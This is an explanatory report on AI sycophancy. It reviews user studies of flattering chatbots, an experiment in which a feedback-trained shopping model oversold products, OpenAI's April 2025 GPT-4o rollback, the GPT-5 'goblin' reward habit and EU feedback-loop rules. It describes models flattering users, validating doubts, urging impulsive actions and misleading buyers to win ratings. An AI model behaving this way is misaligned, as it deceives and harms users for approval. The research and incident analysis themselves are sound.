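Researchers can measure how advice about a quarrel changes people's judgement, even though such advice seldom has a correct answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone who had described a dispute on a Reddit forum and been blamed by its members. They then read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticised what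 they had done.

The table shows how much the supportive replies changed participants' answers, compared with the critical ones. All the scales go up to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
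| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its stated source (human or AI) significantly affected these judgements, although people rated replies more highly when told they came from a human.

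The experiments compare agreement with disapproval and include no neutral adviser. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical model was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery. The live chats also dealt with deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants reported their intentions straight after the chat, and the team did not check what they later did.

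Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice.

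They also became less satisfied with their real social lives, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation. They did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less humble about their own opinions. The harm was small and specific, and the team had preregistered the satisfaction measure only as exploratory. The team had also chosen dilemmas in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, where flattery should matter most.

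Expert review could replace users' ratings of advice, but experts may like the same things users do. In *When AI Gives Advice*, which reports two studies with 210 participants in all, experts compared AI advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit. They ranked the AI advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so the experts evidently noticed that GPT-4o flattered more and still preferred it. The experts judged only the text of the advice, so their rankings do not show whether it would have helped anyone.

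### Time spent and advice followed

Products often use behaviour as a substitute for ratings, on the assumption that people spend time on what is good for them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI examined how much time 981 people spent using ChatGPT. The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or free topics.

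The random assignments made little difference. Loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 0.04 lower with the neutral voice than with text and 0.03 lower with the engaging voice. Emotional dependence on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.07 lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the engaging one. Personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 compared with free topics but lowered dependence by 0.06. These estimates adjust for time spent, which is risky because the voice itself affected how long people used the chatbot. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text.

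Participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

In the most quoted result, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a lonely month may chat more, so the trial does not show that longer use caused the loneliness.

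The association went the other way for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used Ash on more days and for more minutes were functioning better after four weeks. Days and minutes each explained only about 0.6 to 2.2 percent of the variation, and the number of messages explained no detectable variation. Three of the four authors are affiliated with Slingshot AI. This result is also a correlation, and people who are recovering may find it easier to keep up a routine. Still, the two studies suggest that a developer cannot tell whether more time spent is good or bad without knowing what the product is for.

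Whether users follow advice may be no better than their ratings as a signal of whether it benefits them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. After discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent of participants later reported following its advice. Participants rated their well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The paper reports no significant long-term gain in well-being compared with casual conversation. The advice may still have helped with a particular problem without changing how people felt overall.

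### Asking the same person later

Delayed ratings let users judge a service after seeing its consequences. *RLHS* tested this with 200 people and a shopping chatbot. Each participant had to ask the chatbot which products met a given requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Half used a model trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep it, and everyone rated the service again.

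The study also calculated each participant's true benefit. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $2,000 when a suitable one was available for $1,500 scored 0.75.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
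| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

Based on people's first ratings, a developer would have considered the two models equally good, although customers of the model trained without hindsight would on average have been better off buying nothing. First ratings correlated with people's true benefit for the model trained with hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other. Immediate ratings can therefore be good evidence of benefit while a model is honest, but may stop being so once training has taught it to oversell.

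These participants changed their minds because they had learned a fact, and shoppers learn such facts quickly. People can also change their minds through familiarity alone. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, relationship-seeking chatbots lost appeal over time, and the researchers conclude that short-term preferences overestimate long-term approval. Attachment did not fade in the same way. About 23 percent of participants came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder when conversations ended. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. A delayed rating would record the drop in enjoyment, but a measure of continued use might record only the attachment.

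Ordinary thumbs ratings sometimes capture regret too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on real conversations with Claude that showed signs the chatbot had distorted users' values or actions. These conversations got a smaller share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which the paper attributes to the regret users often expressed in them. Regret that users feel only after closing the chat doesn't appear in the conversation.

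### Where ratings and outcomes agree

Several trials found that the chatbot people preferred also benefited them. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a single session with a chatbot produced a lasting reduction in distress. The 94 people who rated the chatbot gave it a recommendation score of 7.9 out of 10, while 109 people who had only answered surveys gave the surveys 5.8. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot with a written questionnaire and a control condition among about 320 people. The chatbot improved progress towards goals and got the highest recommendation score, 6.8 against 5.5 for the questionnaire and 4.7 for the control. Two weeks later, its lead over the control in recommendation scores had shrunk from 0.86 to 0.32 standard deviations, so even in this trial the first ratings overstated people's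 later opinion of the chatbot.

These trials compare a chatbot with a survey or a form. They show that ratings can identify a useful product, but a developer tuning a model has the harder task of choosing between two similar answers from the same chatbot. Ratings can also miss a benefit. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people tended to walk more with an empathetic version of an exercise coach, although they may not have consciously noticed the difference between versions. This evidence is weak because 18 participants did not complete the six-week study.

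The wording of the question may matter as much as its timing. Participants in Kirk's trial rated relationship-seeking chatbots as more engaging but not as more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points out of 100), and their helpfulness ratings stayed steady all month. But people in Ibrahim's three-week study rated the sycophantic version as more helpful, so asking about helpfulness did not protect against flattery there. Narrower questions worked better in another of Ibrahim's experiments, with 391 people. The sycophantic version scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for making people feel validated, but only 0.07 higher, a non-significant difference, for practical advice and new perspectives. A developer who asked about each separately could reward the advice without rewarding the validation.

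### The objection that this is paternalistic

One objection to training against what users say they like is that the developer puts its own view of their interests ahead of theirs. Ibrahim's last experiment gives this objection some support. In it, 500 people each talked briefly to all three unlabelled versions (sycophantic, neutral and challenging), and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. The harm measured in the three-week study was also small, at a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Researchers' outcome measures contain value judgements too. For example, Cheng's team counts willingness to apologise as good, but some people apologise too much.

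One reply is that users' preferences conflict, so a developer that follows ratings is already choosing between them. Ibrahim's team asked 228 people what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. Participants valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Those who later picked the sycophantic version mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

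Another reply is that many users do not know they are choosing flattery. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the flattering model as objective or fair. Someone who wants an impartial opinion and mistakes flattery for one has not chosen to be flattered. Users' ratings also leave out the other person in a quarrel, who may deserve an apology.

Delayed ratings avoid much of the objection because users still judge by their own standards. A shopper who returns a television after discovering it lacks 8K resolution is correcting their earlier rating, and a developer that trains on the correction does not impose its own values. Delayed ratings answer the objection less well for slow effects such as attachment, because the chatbot may have changed what the person wants before they rate it again, as it did to Bob in Carroll's example.

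The objection is strongest when users know what they are getting and any harm falls only on them, as when an adult asks a fictional character for encouragement. A labelled setting would let these users choose flattery without making it the default for the 45 percent who preferred another style. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that a choice of styles would be enough and want developers to change the models themselves. But the versions in their experiment had no labels, and the researchers leave open whether people would still choose flattery after a warning about its effects.

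## OpenAI's reports on flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

In April 2025, OpenAI made a flattering version of GPT-4o the default in ChatGPT, which had roughly 500 million weekly users. It withdrew that version within days and published two reports on what had gone wrong. A year later, it published a third report, about its models repeatedly mentioning goblins.

### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI prepared many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose among them. It kept the handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety tests and tried these on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses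 of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily.

HH also went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

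The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one exchange in which a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

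### How several small changes could add up

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable responses.

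The primary signal can lose influence even if nobody alters it, because every new signal reduces its share of the total reward. OpenAI also tests many adjustments separately before it combines them, which can hide a problem. Suppose an honest and a flattering answer start out equally likely, and the primary reward puts the honest one 0.30 ahead. Three changes then favour the flattering answer by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. With a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05, the best policy gives the flattering answer these probabilities:

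| Changes included | Flattering answer's lead in reward | Its probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | 0.2% |
| Thumbs ratings only | −0.15 | 4.7% |
| Memory only | −0.20 | 1.8% |
| Fresher data only | −0.20 | 1.8% |
| All three | +0.05 | 73% |

Each change looks acceptable in its own test, but the model with all the changes combined flatters most of the time. The numbers in this example are invented, and memory and fresher data may not act through the reward, but OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

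### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew first-hand the dates, what went into the update and its own test results. It was more tentative about the cause of the sycophancy, and its "early assessment" was that each change may have played a part. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. All three accounts implicate user approval, but none describes the most direct test, which would be to train the same version again without the thumbs reward and compare the two.

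It is also unclear how new the thumbs reward was. In its first account, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it said the April update introduced an additional signal based on them. Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Earlier updates may have used them less directly.

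OpenAI called the responses of the version it restored more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, known as GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward first appeared in HH, it cannot explain the flattery in GG. Raters and AI judges can also prefer pleasant answers, so the primary reward may have had some of the same bias.

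HH was fully in use for only a few days, so GG matters more for judging harm. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The journalists describe the chatbot as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer, long after HH was no longer in use. These cases cannot show how much the training contributed, because people in distress may also use a chatbot more. OpenAI could not have supplied its own count because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

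### What each check found

OpenAI ran several kinds of check before the release, and most of them favoured it:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
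| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some found it slightly off |
| Sycophancy test for launch | Not in place | None |

The A/B test was a weak check on the thumbs reward because it counted thumbs ratings, which training had rewarded. Meta's test of heart reactions had the same weakness. The A/B result could still be correct, because the complaints after the release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and a typical user may well have liked HH. In one of Ibrahim's experiments, a small majority most wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. But the A/B test could not show whether the praise was deserved.

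OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, already told models not to be sycophantic, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI had started work on sycophancy evaluations, but they were not part of its launch process. Anthropic, by contrast, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI had also not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

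OpenAI launched the update because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the launch. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, because testers may also have had doubts about updates that turned out well. A record of how often their doubts proved right would help OpenAI decide how much weight to give them.

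### A reward for sounding nerdy

In its first report, OpenAI listed letting users choose among several default personalities as one remedy. One such personality, Nerdy, led to the second incident. In its system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this style.

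OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the problem to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

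After GPT-5.4 appeared, employees and users noticed many more creatures, and OpenAI looked at where they came from. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore far higher under Nerdy than elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The instruction to be playful could explain part of this difference, but not why goblins had become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit.

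Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It does not prove that the word itself raised the score, since a playful answer may contain a goblin but score well for other reasons. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again would test whether the word made a difference. The habit of mentioning goblins would spread in either case, as the earlier formula for traits implies.

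### How the goblins outlasted the personality

OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy personality, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it. The company therefore tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which showed that the habit learned with the prompt had carried over to conversations without it.

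Reused training data could then reinforce the habit. During reinforcement learning, responses that mentioned creatures tended to get more reward. OpenAI later used some model-written responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained to imitate them became more likely to mention goblins whatever the prompt, and so produced more examples that mentioned them.

GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit could persist without the personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples of both words. A wider search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

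However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training may have included the Nerdy reward as well as the contaminated examples. OpenAI's evidence does not separate their effects. OpenAI could measure how much the reused data contributed by training two copies of the model, one on filtered examples and one on unfiltered examples, both without the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI removed the reward from training and filtered out examples containing creature words. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. It also published a command for users who wanted to restore them.

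### Which monitoring would have caught each fault

The GPT-4o update flattered users because they rewarded flattery in their ratings. The goblins in GPT-5 came from a reward that OpenAI designed, so they could appear whether or not users liked them. Replacing users' ratings with a written standard would have addressed the flattery but not the goblins, because scores for a written standard can also favour an irrelevant habit.

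OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, but about four months passed between its first count of goblins and the retirement of Nerdy, and the next model still had the habit. The main reason is probably that the flattery was easier to notice in a single conversation. Absurd praise for a bad business idea is obvious, whereas a single mention of a goblin can seem charming, and the pattern appears only across many conversations. A harmful habit could last just as long if it looked harmless in each answer.

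A targeted test could have caught the flattery before release. For example, a developer could show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and measure how much more favorably the model judges the user's. It would have been important to test the combined update, because each change alone might have passed.

Nobody would have thought to write a test for goblins in advance, so developers would do better to compare word frequencies between versions routinely. If "goblin" appeared in 1 of every 10,000 responses and then became 175 percent more common, a developer would expect 10 mentions in 100,000 responses from the old version and 27 or 28 in 100,000 from the new one, a difference of almost three standard errors. Someone tracking 50,000 words at once would need a much stricter threshold to avoid thousands of false alarms. Half a million responses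 per version would be enough to detect the increase at that threshold, and ChatGPT's traffic could supply them very quickly.

Counting alone was not enough, though, as OpenAI had counted goblins in November and did not pursue the result. Breaking the count down by personality eventually pointed to the Nerdy personality, and comparing scores for responses with and without the word identified the reward. Meta's character team similarly compares chosen and rejected responses, which can reveal a habit before users see it. OpenAI may now find such links sooner, because its investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour.

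### What changed in OpenAI's launches

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

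OpenAI then trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, which it considered more effective than changing the system prompt. On prompts that could elicit a bad response, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. In early A/B tests of the main model, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

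The figures from real traffic are more persuasive, because a model can learn to do well on the kind of prompts used to train it. But if the same grader produced both the training reward and the test scores, all these figures could miss forms of flattery that the grader does not detect. The card also sets no sycophancy score above which OpenAI would refuse to launch a model.

More recent launch conditions also cover other risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. It also reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of how a model handles emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests address dependence on a chatbot more directly than a sycophancy score does, since a model can encourage dependence without flattering anyone.

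OpenAI has been less clear about engagement. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. According to the employees, HH did well on daily return.

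Competition keeps that measure important. Some users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal by making its product more useful or by making users more attached to it.

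### Sycophancy in 2026 models

AI models still flatter users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about investments, charity, public policy and similar matters. The participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. To see whether this was typical, the researchers sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

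Even so, talking to the chatbot moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that AI advice would drive them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments. When the team instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people converged less but did not move further apart.

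Participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with the experiments in which people preferred flattery. But Cheng's team compared flattery with criticism, and Ibrahim's compared it with neutrality, while this study compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Users may like some validation but dislike more. They may also want flattery less when choosing investments than when describing a quarrel. Average effects on such decisions are also weak evidence about people prone to delusions, or about conversations that last for weeks.

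*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 1,000 prompts, both in their consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that developers use. As its title indicates, the results can differ between the two, so a model's score through a programming interface may not describe what ordinary users get. Part of the study uses pairs of prompts that present a dispute from opposite sides, to check whether a model agrees with whoever is asking. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o judges three other aspects of sycophancy.

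### What EU law requires on feedback loops

OpenAI's reforms are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act regulates feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Under Article 15(4), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of these systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops that remain.

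The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit and controlling safety components in transport. A company's recruitment software, for example, might learn from managers' past hiring decisions. If it wrongly ranks graduates of one college low, managers seldom interview or hire them, and the next round of data appears to confirm the ranking. Article 15(4) would require the developer to guard against this, perhaps by having managers also review a random sample of low-ranked applicants.

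The rule would not have applied to either of OpenAI's incidents, because ordinary conversation with a chatbot is not a high-risk use. Otherwise, the goblin incident resembles the loop the rule describes. The article also doesn't specify whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it in batches and keeps it fixed between releases, as chatbot companies usually do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the Act's robustness rules, including those in Article 15.

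The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems put on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by the time of its October 2026 update.
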